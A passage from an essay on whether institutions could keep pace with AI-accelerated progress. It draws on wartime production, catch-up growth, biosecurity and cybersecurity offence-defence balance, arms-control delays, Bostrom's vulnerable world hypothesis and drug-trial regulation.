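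Privatisation and unemployment cannot account for the whole rise in deaths among Russian men, because some of the men who died had probably been kept alive until then by a campaign against drinking. Men's life expectancy fell from 64.4 years in 1965 to 61.7 in 1984. The campaign then brought it back to its earlier level within a few years, but the government abruptly abandoned the campaign and alcohol became easy to get again. By 1994 life expectancy was about four years lower than in 1984 and about seven years lower than at its peak during the campaign.

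### The American war economy

Defence spending rose from under 2% of American output in 1940 to 36% in 1944, according to the historian Christopher Tassava. *The Production Record*, part of an official history of the air force, reports that American factories built about 13,000 aircraft in 1940, fewer than half of them military. In 1944 they built more than 96,000 military planes, most of them much larger and more complex. Growth varied widely across industries, and steel output only doubled between 1939 and 1943.

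Manufacturers achieved this mainly by reorganising production. Assembly lines divided the work into simple steps that unskilled people could learn quickly. By January 1944, Boeing's Seattle plant needed 18,600 hours of labour to build a B-17 bomber, down from 35,400 a year earlier. Combat kept creating demands for new features, and adding them during assembly would have halted the lines. The air force therefore let factories keep building standard models and had separate centres modify the planes afterwards.

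Experienced managers were harder to supply. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 five years later. A study quoted in *The Production Record* found that the time managers needed to build working teams was among the main limits on the speed of expansion.

Government coordination was disorganized for most of the war. President Roosevelt created a War Resources Board in August 1939 and dissolved it that November. Three more bodies followed before the War Production Board in January 1942, and the Office of War Mobilization became the dominant agency only in 1943. The system for ranking contracts broke down because officials gave the top rating, A-1, to almost every contract. They added higher ratings, up to AAA, but overused those too.

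Many historians credit the eventual success to the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed steel, copper and aluminium. Landon-Lane and Rockoff disagree in *The Paradox of Planning* (1996). The plan became compulsory only in July 1943, when the United States was already starting to cut back munitions production. They argue that early output was low because factories take time to build, and that markets did much of the coordinating. If they are right, an economy can speed up enormously while officials are still settling who is in charge. That is encouraging for production but much less so for dangerous technologies, which need working supervision from the start.

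The wartime burden was broad and mostly temporary. The number of Americans who had to pay federal taxes rose from 4 million in 1939 to 43 million in 1945, and about 15 million civilians moved to another county. The share of women working outside the home peaked at 36% in 1944 and fell back to about a quarter by 1947. Unemployment fell from 14.6% in 1940 to 1.2% in 1944, so much of the growth came from putting idle people to work, which an economy already near full employment could not repeat.

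### From catching up to the frontier

Judged by income alone, a compressed century would not be far outside past experience. In the figures Broadberry and colleagues use, Japanese income per head rose about three and a half times between 1955 and 1970, which matches a century of productivity growth in MacAskill and Moorhouse's model. Income is not quite the same as productivity, though, because it also rises when firms install more machines.

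Japan, however, was catching up. It could buy machines that already worked, and its planners could see what a rich industrial country looked like. As Japan drew level with Britain, growth in its output per worker fell from 7.3% a year between 1955 and 1973 to 3.4% between 1973 and 1990, and then to 1.1%. A financial crash and an ageing population contributed to the later slowdown, but one would also expect growth to slow as a country has less left to copy.

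In an AI-driven century, AI might supply the new technology, so having none to copy would matter less. But governments would still have no institutions to copy. Meiji officials could compare several foreign armies, some with long records in war, whereas nobody has yet governed a country where AIs outnumber people. Governments could learn from whichever of them acted first, but someone would still have to wait to see whether a new rule worked, and waiting would do more harm in a decade of rapid change.

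Slower change also allows the young to replace the old. A South Korean who was 25 in 1960 was 60 in 1995, so by then most jobs had passed to people who grew up during the boom. If working lives last 40 years, only about a quarter of jobs open up through retirement in a decade. If change comes that fast, everyone else has to learn new work or lose their jobs. In the former Soviet states, working-age men suffered most from the rise in deaths. American war plants did train huge numbers of people quickly, but for simple, repetitive tasks. AI might well take over tasks like those first, leaving people with work that needs the kind of judgement aircraft managers took years to acquire.

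The successes are also a selected sample. Economists often count South Korea and Taiwan as the only countries larger than a city-state to have achieved rapid growth since 1945 and sustained it. Other attempts ended in disaster, such as the Great Leap Forward, which China's leaders launched in 1958 hoping to overtake British steel production within 15 years. The famine that followed killed tens of millions of people. Even whether reforms count as a success depends on when they are judged. The Meiji reforms look like a triumph in 1912, but the reformers had made military leaders answerable only to the emperor, and in the 1930s civilian cabinets could not restrain them. By 1945 much of urban Japan was in ruins.

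Still, pessimists have often underestimated capable states. When Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year in May 1940, many experts thought it impossible, but four years later American factories built almost twice as many. Many Americans then feared that peace would bring back the Depression, but it did not return when defence spending fell from 37.5% of output in 1945 to 5.5% in 1947. Lee links South Korea's 1997 financial crisis to excessive debt and overinvestment by big firms, but the country recovered quickly.

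These governments did best when they had a clear goal and could easily tell whether they were reaching it. They could count planes, for example, but the safety of a new technology is much harder to measure. The most dramatic wartime success was a weapon, the atomic bomb. Scientists in Chicago produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, and by August 1945 a project employing more than 100,000 people had built the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

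## Could defences and arms control keep up with new weapons?

Scientists built the atomic bomb in under three years, but governments took almost 25 more years to bring a treaty against its spread into force. There is still no reliable defence against a large nuclear attack. If AI sped up weapons research, people might have to wait longer for protection, or face more threats at once that they can't defend against. How bad this became would depend on which steps AI sped up.

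### How faster design can widen the gap

Suppose a new threat takes 10 years to design and is dangerous as soon as the design is finished. The defence against it takes 8 years to design and another 5 to manufacture and distribute. If work on both starts at the same time, the threat arrives in year 10 and the defence in year 13, so people have no protection for 3 years.

Suppose AI makes design ten times faster, while factories and delivery keep their present speed. The threat arrives after 1 year. Designers finish the defence in 0.8 years, but it still takes 5 more to reach people. The gap grows to 4.8 years, even though AI sped up both sides' designers equally, because the defenders' head start on manufacturing shrinks from two years to about ten weeks.

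Under other assumptions, faster design narrows the gap. If the defence took 12 years to design, faster design would cut the gap from 7 years to 5.2. If defenders could not start until they had seen the threat, it would cut the gap from 13 years to 5.8. But threats would also come more often. If a new threat came every 10 years and each went 13 years without a defence, an average of 1.3 threats would have no defence at any given time. If a new one came every year and each went 5.8 years without a defence, the average would be 5.8.

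The example also assumes that the attacker has nothing to build. Tanks and missiles need factories too, so faster design would favour attackers who use them much less. And if every step, including manufacturing, ran ten times faster, the original gap would shrink to under four months.

### Pathogens and vaccines

Biology comes closest to the bad case. As Chan and colleagues point out, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one person at a time. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within about two days of the virus's genome becoming public, thanks to years of earlier research on related viruses, so designing it ten times faster would have saved less than two days. Yet at the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income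 countries had received a dose of any Covid vaccine.

Stephen Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarises a report from August 2025 by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They compare attack and defence in biology and think attackers have four advantages:

- Pathogens spread faster than people can develop and deliver treatments.
- Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response staff cost billions.
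- An attacker can choose any of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or engineer a new variant, and defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- Attackers can fail and try again, while a single failure of defence could be catastrophic.

Defenders have more money, better laboratories and open access to science, because attackers must work in secret. Cheaper biotechnology and AI could erode that advantage.

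The point about failure seems too pessimistic. Health authorities stopped the 2003 SARS outbreak after about 8,000 cases without a vaccine, mainly by finding and isolating patients. A virus that spreads before people feel ill would be much harder to stop. Attackers also make basic mistakes. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but used a harmless vaccine strain.

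AI might help attackers avoid such mistakes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

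The trial showed signs of a small benefit from AI. In the AI group, 69% of people grew cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect on completion. It also tested beginners using models that are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do with the models of late 2026.

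Defences are also improving. A factory that makes mRNA vaccines can switch to a vaccine for a new disease by changing only the RNA sequence. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), a defence publication, argues that this makes biological weapons less attractive, because attackers can no longer count on having many months before a vaccine is available. It concedes that detecting an attack and delivering the vaccine are harder problems. Despite the potential of mRNA vaccines for defence, the US government cut about $500 million of mRNA research in 2025.

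### When more effort helps the defender

Some defences get better when both sides invest more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) divides the defender's investment by the least an attacker could invest and still expect a given degree of success. If this ratio rises as the defender invests more, greater investment favours the attacker, and if it falls, greater investment favours the defender. In its models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, increasing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

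Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall adds little protection because the enemy can go around it, so the second half adds much more than the first. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked through Belgium in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drone swarms may follow the same pattern, but missile defence probably doesn't.

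Defending software means finding and repairing a finite number of flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender independently find the same share of them. The attacker can use any flaw it has found that the defender has not yet repaired.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs half of those in time |
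|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | about 10 |
| 50% | 25 | about 38 |
| 90% | 9 | about 50 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 |

The middle column shows the pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, in which AI that finds nearly every flaw would eventually favour the defender. In the last column, the defender never gains the advantage, because finding flaws gets faster while repair does not. Real programs also change, and each new version can add flaws.

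Many organisations belong in the last column. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. They argue that such firms have been fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce and chose more profitable targets. If AI does the attackers' work cheaply, less profitable targets will lose that protection.

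### Patches and codes in 2026

This argument had an early test in 2026, when AI systems had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, notes that defenders can use the same ability, as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did with Anthropic's Mythos model. Organisations then had to install many fixes quickly, and hurried fixes can break things.

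Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws found by AI, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, November 2026). The government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack caused them, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage, so the outages as a group prove little. But the NSA's case does show a dilemma, because testing a patch leaves the flaw open for longer, while skipping the test can take down the system the patch was meant to protect.

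Weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, are harder to repair. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government in 2026 that they had found some. The NSA then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, December 2026). In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but outsiders can't check this while the findings stay secret.

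In reply, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Opposing a slowdown seems right, because if rivals are likely to find the same weaknesses, a pause mostly delays the people who would build replacements. The NSA also both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so it might have reasons to keep a weakness secret that have little to do with public safety.

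But the case for delaying publication is strong, because replacing a cryptographic method takes so long. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a widely used method for verifying data, was weaker than it should be. Others demonstrated a practical attack in 2017, and US federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to stop using it. Replacing a broken encryption method also doesn't protect messages that were intercepted earlier, because anyone who stored them can still decrypt them.

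### Treaties against weapons

Arms control can help where defence is impossible, but it has usually arrived late.

| Weapon | When it appeared | Main international limit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force 1970 | 25 years |
| VX, a nerve agent | Early 1950s | Chemical Weapons Convention, in force 1997 | About 45 years |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | First US–Soviet limits on numbers, 1972 | 15 years |
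| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 1970 | US–Russian treaty signed in 1993, never in force | No lasting ban |
| Germ weapons | 1930s and 1940s | Biological Weapons Convention, in force 1975 | 30 years or more |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Never deployed | Outer Space Treaty, in force 1967 | Ahead of the weapon |

In the 25 years after the first atomic test, states developed the hydrogen bomb, the intercontinental missile, the missile submarine and the multiple-warhead missile. At ten times the speed, these would arrive in two and a half years, which is less than the roughly three years negotiators spent just on the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Missiles and submarines need factories, so a tenfold speed-up is less plausible for them than for software or pathogens.

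Governments can agree on arms control quickly when they want to and already know one another's positions. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to finish a ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They had been arguing about test bans for years. Governments facing an unfamiliar weapon would not have that preparation.

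Late treaties can still do a lot of good. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and by 2023 the members of the chemical weapons treaty had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But nuclear weapons have been easier to control because bomb fuel is hard to make, requiring rare materials and large plants that inspectors can look for. Germ weapons are easier to hide. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and secretly expanded its programme. AI-designed pathogens and cyberweapons would also be easier to hide than nuclear weapons, so even a treaty signed in time might not hold.

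### A warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* to try to prevent a danger that did not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. The scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack them. The bacteria could then spread widely and kill people, animals and plants.

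The scientists thought that making a mirror cell would take at least another decade. They recommended that nobody try without strong evidence that it would be safe, and that funders not support such work. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped.

The conditions for restraint were unusually good. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, no industry depended on the work, and an army would gain little from a germ that could destroy its own country's crops. The scientists also had a decade to persuade every capable laboratory to hold back. If AI cut that to a year, they would have more laboratories to persuade in less time, because easier tools would let more of them do the work. Malicious people can also learn from a public warning what to pursue.

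### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world output lasting more than a decade. The default condition has three features:

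- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

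Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | What makes devastation likely | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technology is so destructive and easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction can cause it | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors are able to devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so | A nuclear power that can strike first without suffering retaliation |
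| 2b | Very many actors have incentives to do slight damage, which adds up to devastation | Global warming several times more severe than the real one |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, so that discovering it leads by default to accidental devastation | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

There is some precedent for accidents of this last kind. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, with an upper limit of 8. The actual explosion reached 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

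Nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom leaves the question open, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that there is none. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contrasts that hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such technologies are extremely unlikely even if the world stays semi-anarchic. Civilisation's survival so far doesn't show that the world is friendly. Nielsen points out that only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, while a researcher who understands physics or biology can search for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, where fire is unknown. Its inhabitants would feel safe until they learned enough chemistry to make a spark that could burn the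 whole surface.

### What faster drawing changes

Making the same inventions faster does not raise the chance that one of them is a black ball. Suppose a century of progress brings 1,000 major inventions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a black ball. The chance of at least one black ball is just under 10%, whether the inventions take a hundred years or ten. But the average time between inventions falls from about five weeks to under four days, which leaves much less time to respond to each.

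When progress is faster, pausing to check for hidden risks also means giving up more of it. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. Fear of a German bomb might have made them go ahead anyway. In a compressed century, a ten-year delay would mean giving up a hundred years of progress while rivals carried on.

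Faster progress can also reduce some risks. The risk of an accidental war fought with existing nuclear weapons, for example, grows more with time than with invention, so a civilisation that reached better protection in fewer years would spend less time exposed to it. Some critics of Bostrom also argue that most dangerous technologies have an antidote yet to be discovered, and that faster invention would bring it sooner. This argument holds if people can use the antidote as soon as they discover it. If they first need years to make and distribute it, the calculation behind the 4.8-year gap applies, and faster invention can leave them exposed for longer.

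### Watching everyone

Bostrom thinks that a general ability to survive black balls would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI analyses the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. It would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1% of world output.

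Bostrom doesn't claim that the world should build this system. He says he has not weighed all the arguments, which critics sometimes miss. His most persuasive point is that such a system would take many years to build and make reliable, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. He suggests that governments could build the capacity in advance without fully using it, and require several independent bodies to consent before anyone could see the data.

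Even a very accurate system for identifying people who want to cause mass destruction would flag far more innocent people than dangerous ones. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass destruction, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag about eight million innocent people. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of dangerous people would cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, because one person using the worst of these weapons is enough to cause mass destruction.

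The larger danger is that the government running the surveillance system could use it to entrench itself, leaving citizens little chance of organising against it. Domestic surveillance would also do little to stop a state from launching a first strike, and might make that state better at waging war. A world government could in principle ban such strikes, but if a harmful ideology captured it, no other country would be left to show a better way. A decade of rapid progress strengthens Bostrom's argument for preparing early, but officials would also have to design the safeguards in a hurry. Since nobody knows whether a black ball exists, the case for watching everyone is weak.

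Narrower controls restrict liberty less. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in certain laboratories, and letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling DNA-making machines to everyone. Guerra, who led a RAND study of biosecurity and AI, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that legitimate scientists should have tiered access to the most dangerous biological data. Such limits could slow useful research and would not stop a state, but they make attacks harder where materials or knowledge are still scarce.

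In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann expected no general remedy. He rejected a ban on dangerous technology as unrealistic and put his hope in patient day-to-day judgement. This is sensible advice when people can learn from the results of one judgement before making the next, but a century of progress compressed into a few years would make that difficult.

### Protective technology first

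Many of Bostrom's critics prefer differential technological development, an idea he also supports. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. The order in which people invent technologies matters even if they will eventually invent everything that is possible.

In the invented example, effort would do most good if it went into making and distributing the defence faster. With design running ten times faster, the gap was 4.8 years. Designing the defence instantly would cut it only to 4 years. Building factories and delivery networks beforehand, so that these steps took one year instead of five, would cut it to 0.8 years.

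Brundage's *Operation Patchlight* proposes that AI companies give software defenders early access to new models and cheap computing power, and that funders pay for repairs to open-source code that many organisations share. This would give defenders a head start like the one they lose when weapons are designed faster. It would help a well-staffed power company far more than a small firm that ignores its updates, unless someone else installs the repairs for it.

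Defences can also make an attack more likely. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, partly because a country that could block retaliation might be more willing to strike first. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people worried about catastrophe put too much faith in defensive technology and too little in the political institutions that investigate threats and maintain alliances. This warning is fair for missile defence, and perhaps for cyberdefence.

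Filtering and disinfecting air works against many germs at once, including ones nobody has identified, and building owners can install the equipment years before an attack. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) examines physical measures against biological attacks that would be hard to counter in other ways. The obstacle is mostly money. Nielsen observes that markets supply too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. The owner of an office building, for example, pays the whole cost of better filters, but they also protect many people who never enter the building. Nielsen suggests taxing technologies that impose risks on others.

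## Can regulators test new inventions fast enough?

Vaccines and other protective inventions need testing before people can rely on them, as does almost anything else that could hurt its users. Medicine is the best-documented case. A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from an idea to a pharmacy, and AI can shorten some stages of that process much more easily than others.

In discovery, researchers choose a target in the body, usually a protein, find a molecule that acts on it, and test that molecule in cells and animals. The molecule then goes through three phases of trials in people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results, usually within a year. The table shows the agency's general figures for trials, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reproduces.

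| Phase | Participants | Main question | Usual length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Is it better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplied together, these rates mean only 6% or 7% of drugs entering trials get through all three phases. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, puts average success in Phase 3 at 57.8%, which would raise the total to about 13%. The usual estimate, that about 10% of drugs succeed and 90% fail, is between these two figures.

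### What faster discovery would save

Suppose an invention takes 12 years to develop and approve, with 4 years for discovery, 7 for trials and 1 for review. If AI cut discovery time to zero, the process would still take 8 years, making it only 1.5 times faster.

The last column below shows how much of a century's worth of medical discoveries would reach patients within ten years if AI made them at a steady rate over that decade.

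| Change | Years from idea to approval | Speed-up | Discoveries in use within the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1 | None |
| Instant discovery | 8 | 1.5 times | 20% |
| Instant discovery, and trials 45% shorter | About 4.9 | 2.5 times | About 50% |
| One year for everything | 1 | 12 times | 90% |

The 45% is a former FDA commissioner's estimate of wasted time, and Amodei thinks one year is possible for a drug that works very well. Discoveries still in testing when the decade ended would reach patients later, provided regulators can handle many drugs at once.

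Regulators might not be able to keep up. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the FDA approves around 50 new drugs a year, a number that has not risen with AI. If 500 applications arrived each year and the agency could decide only 50, then after ten years 4,500 drugs would be waiting, and the last in the queue would wait another 90 years.

That example illustrates how queues grow and is not a forecast. Fifty is the number of successful drugs, and the FDA could probably decide on more if more arrived. It can also hire more reviewers. A 1992 law let it charge companies fees to pay for them, and typical approval times roughly halved over the next decade. But new reviewers need training, and the FDA can't quickly get more trial volunteers by spending more. The final trials of 500 successful drugs, with 3,000 people each, would need 1.5 million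 participants, before counting trials of the drugs that fail.

### AI-designed drugs in 2026

By mid-November 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The nearest candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In its Phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% of those on placebo. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Nimbus identified the compound in 2020 using physics simulations and machine learning, though the company's head of research doesn't accept the label "first AI-approved drug". Even with unusually clear trial results, the drug will have taken about seven years to get from discovery to an FDA decision.

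AI played a larger part in rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Generative AI proposed both the target and the molecule. In a 12-week Phase 2 trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. Insilico Medicine (2026), which developed the drug, announced in September that it had treated the first patient in Phase 3. The trial should enrol about 320 people at 47 centres in China. Each will take the drug or a placebo for one year, but according to the trial registry, the main results aren't due until October 2029. Finding patients will presumably take up much of the other two years, and a better molecule does little to speed that up.

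It is too early to say whether AI picks better drugs. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that AI-discovered drugs have done better than others in Phase 1, but the advantage may not last in later phases. One candidate for the nerve disease ALS that AI had identified as promising never got beyond an early trial. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, so good results there could mean that AI is better at designing safe molecules but no better at choosing what those molecules should target.

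### How much of the wait is "dead time"?

In April 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, launched an effort to cut "dead time" in drug development. He told reporters that paperwork and other administration took up, on average, 45% of the time between a Phase 1 trial and an application to the agency, according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time*. Trial sites normally send their data to the drug company, which analyses it and passes it to the FDA much later. In two cancer trials, by AstraZeneca and Amgen, the FDA arranged to see signs of benefit or harm as they emerged. If officials already know how a phase is going, the next one can start with little or no gap.

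The 45% deserves some caution, because it came from an official promoting a reform, and some of the paperwork may catch mistakes. It is roughly consistent with a claim by Formation Bio, a company that buys promising drugs and runs their trials, though the company also has a commercial interest. Formation Bio told Perrigo that AI can save up to half of a trial's time by speeding up recruitment, filing and analysis, without shortening the treatment itself.

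Companies and academics asked the FDA to clarify the aims of a wider pilot and set measurable goals for it, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. Makary resigned two weeks after the launch, and the agency has had no permanent commissioner since, as Inquisitr's *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner* (2026) reports. Repeated changes in leadership make it hard to sustain reforms that take years to show results.

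### What the Covid vaccines could and couldn't skip

Moderna gave its first volunteer a Covid vaccine in March 2020, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use that December. Companies began later trial phases while earlier ones were still running, reviewers read data as it came in, and factories made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies normally take these steps one at a time so that they can stop spending if a drug fails.

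Governments took on much of that risk. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, committed more than $10 billion. Australia ordered 51 million doses of a University of Queensland vaccine, but its developers abandoned it in December 2020 because it caused false positives in HIV tests. In a pandemic, such losses are trivial compared with the harm from waiting. They would be much harder to justify for hundreds of ordinary drugs a year, most of which would fail.

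Some steps still took time. Some participants had to catch the virus before researchers could tell whether a vaccine worked. In Pfizer's trial of about 44,000 people, 170 fell ill, 162 of them on placebo, and those cases built up within months only because the virus was spreading so widely. The FDA also wanted at least half of the participants to have two months of safety follow-up after their last dose. Amodei thinks the vaccines should arguably have been approved in about two months, but that would have meant giving up this safety check.

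Even a huge trial can miss rare harms. If none of $n$ people has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. About 22,000 people received Pfizer's vaccine in the trial, so it could easily have missed a side effect that affected one person in 10,000. Doctors recognised that the vaccines could occasionally cause heart inflammation, mostly in young men, only after millions of people had received them.

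### Better drugs or better institutions?

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so that it takes a big study to detect any benefit. The statistics support him. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each group of a trial is

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the average difference between the groups, in standard deviations. A weak drug with $d = 0.2$ needs about 400 patients per group, while a strong one with $d = 0.8$ needs only 25. If AI designed much better drugs, trials could shrink without any change in the rules.

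Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials cheaper and faster, replies that a drug likely to succeed can still need a long trial. Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, has an unusually good animal model, and 83.7% of its Phase 3 trials succeed. Yet only two drugs remain in late development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Investors prefer diseases whose trials produce results sooner. Teslo cites an estimate that getting a therapy to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7% to 23%.

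The example is good evidence that investors avoid slow trials, but weaker evidence against Amodei. A trial of a drug that prevented nearly all fractures would show the benefit sooner and with fewer people. The drug would still need years of follow-up to detect side effects that appear slowly, and this problem would be worse for a drug against ageing.

One remedy is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as bone density that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials and blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque process more than on the science. She also recommends Australia's system, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and the regulator only receives notice. Industry leaders told her informally that sites there can start dosing patients about twice as fast as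 in the United States. In September the FDA (2026) began a more modest experiment in which, before the first trial in people, it reviews parts of an application as they arrive.

Amodei also counts trial rules among the obstacles and hopes AI will help improve them. He and Teslo disagree mostly about how much progress better drugs can bring before the rules improve. Neither has much evidence yet, because no AI-designed drug has had an effect large enough to make its trial easy. Teslo also points out that the problem is circular, because AI needs plentiful data from people to design such drugs, and that data comes from trials.

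### Pressure for weaker evidence

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi warn that companies will press for shorter trials, smaller trials, and sometimes no trials. The companies would be partly right. Suppose a trial passes 90% of drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't. If one candidate in ten works, a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. Relaxing the test so that 10% of useless drugs pass would raise that share to half. If AI made half of all candidates effective, however, only a tenth of the drugs passing the relaxed test would be useless. But nobody could know AI had become that good without first putting many of its drugs through the strict test.

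Surrogate endpoints carry a similar danger. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives. In a trial reported in 1989, two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

Epstein and Niazi propose that regulators say which uncertainty each required test is meant to resolve, and drop the test if something else resolves it. For a near copy of an existing biological medicine, laboratory comparison can make another trial of its benefits unnecessary. For an Alzheimer's drug aimed at a target nobody has tried in people, they would insist on a real trial, however confident the model's prediction was. This seems right, but regulators would have to make a judgement on every drug, which takes time when the queue is long.

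### Other queues, and tests that computers can run

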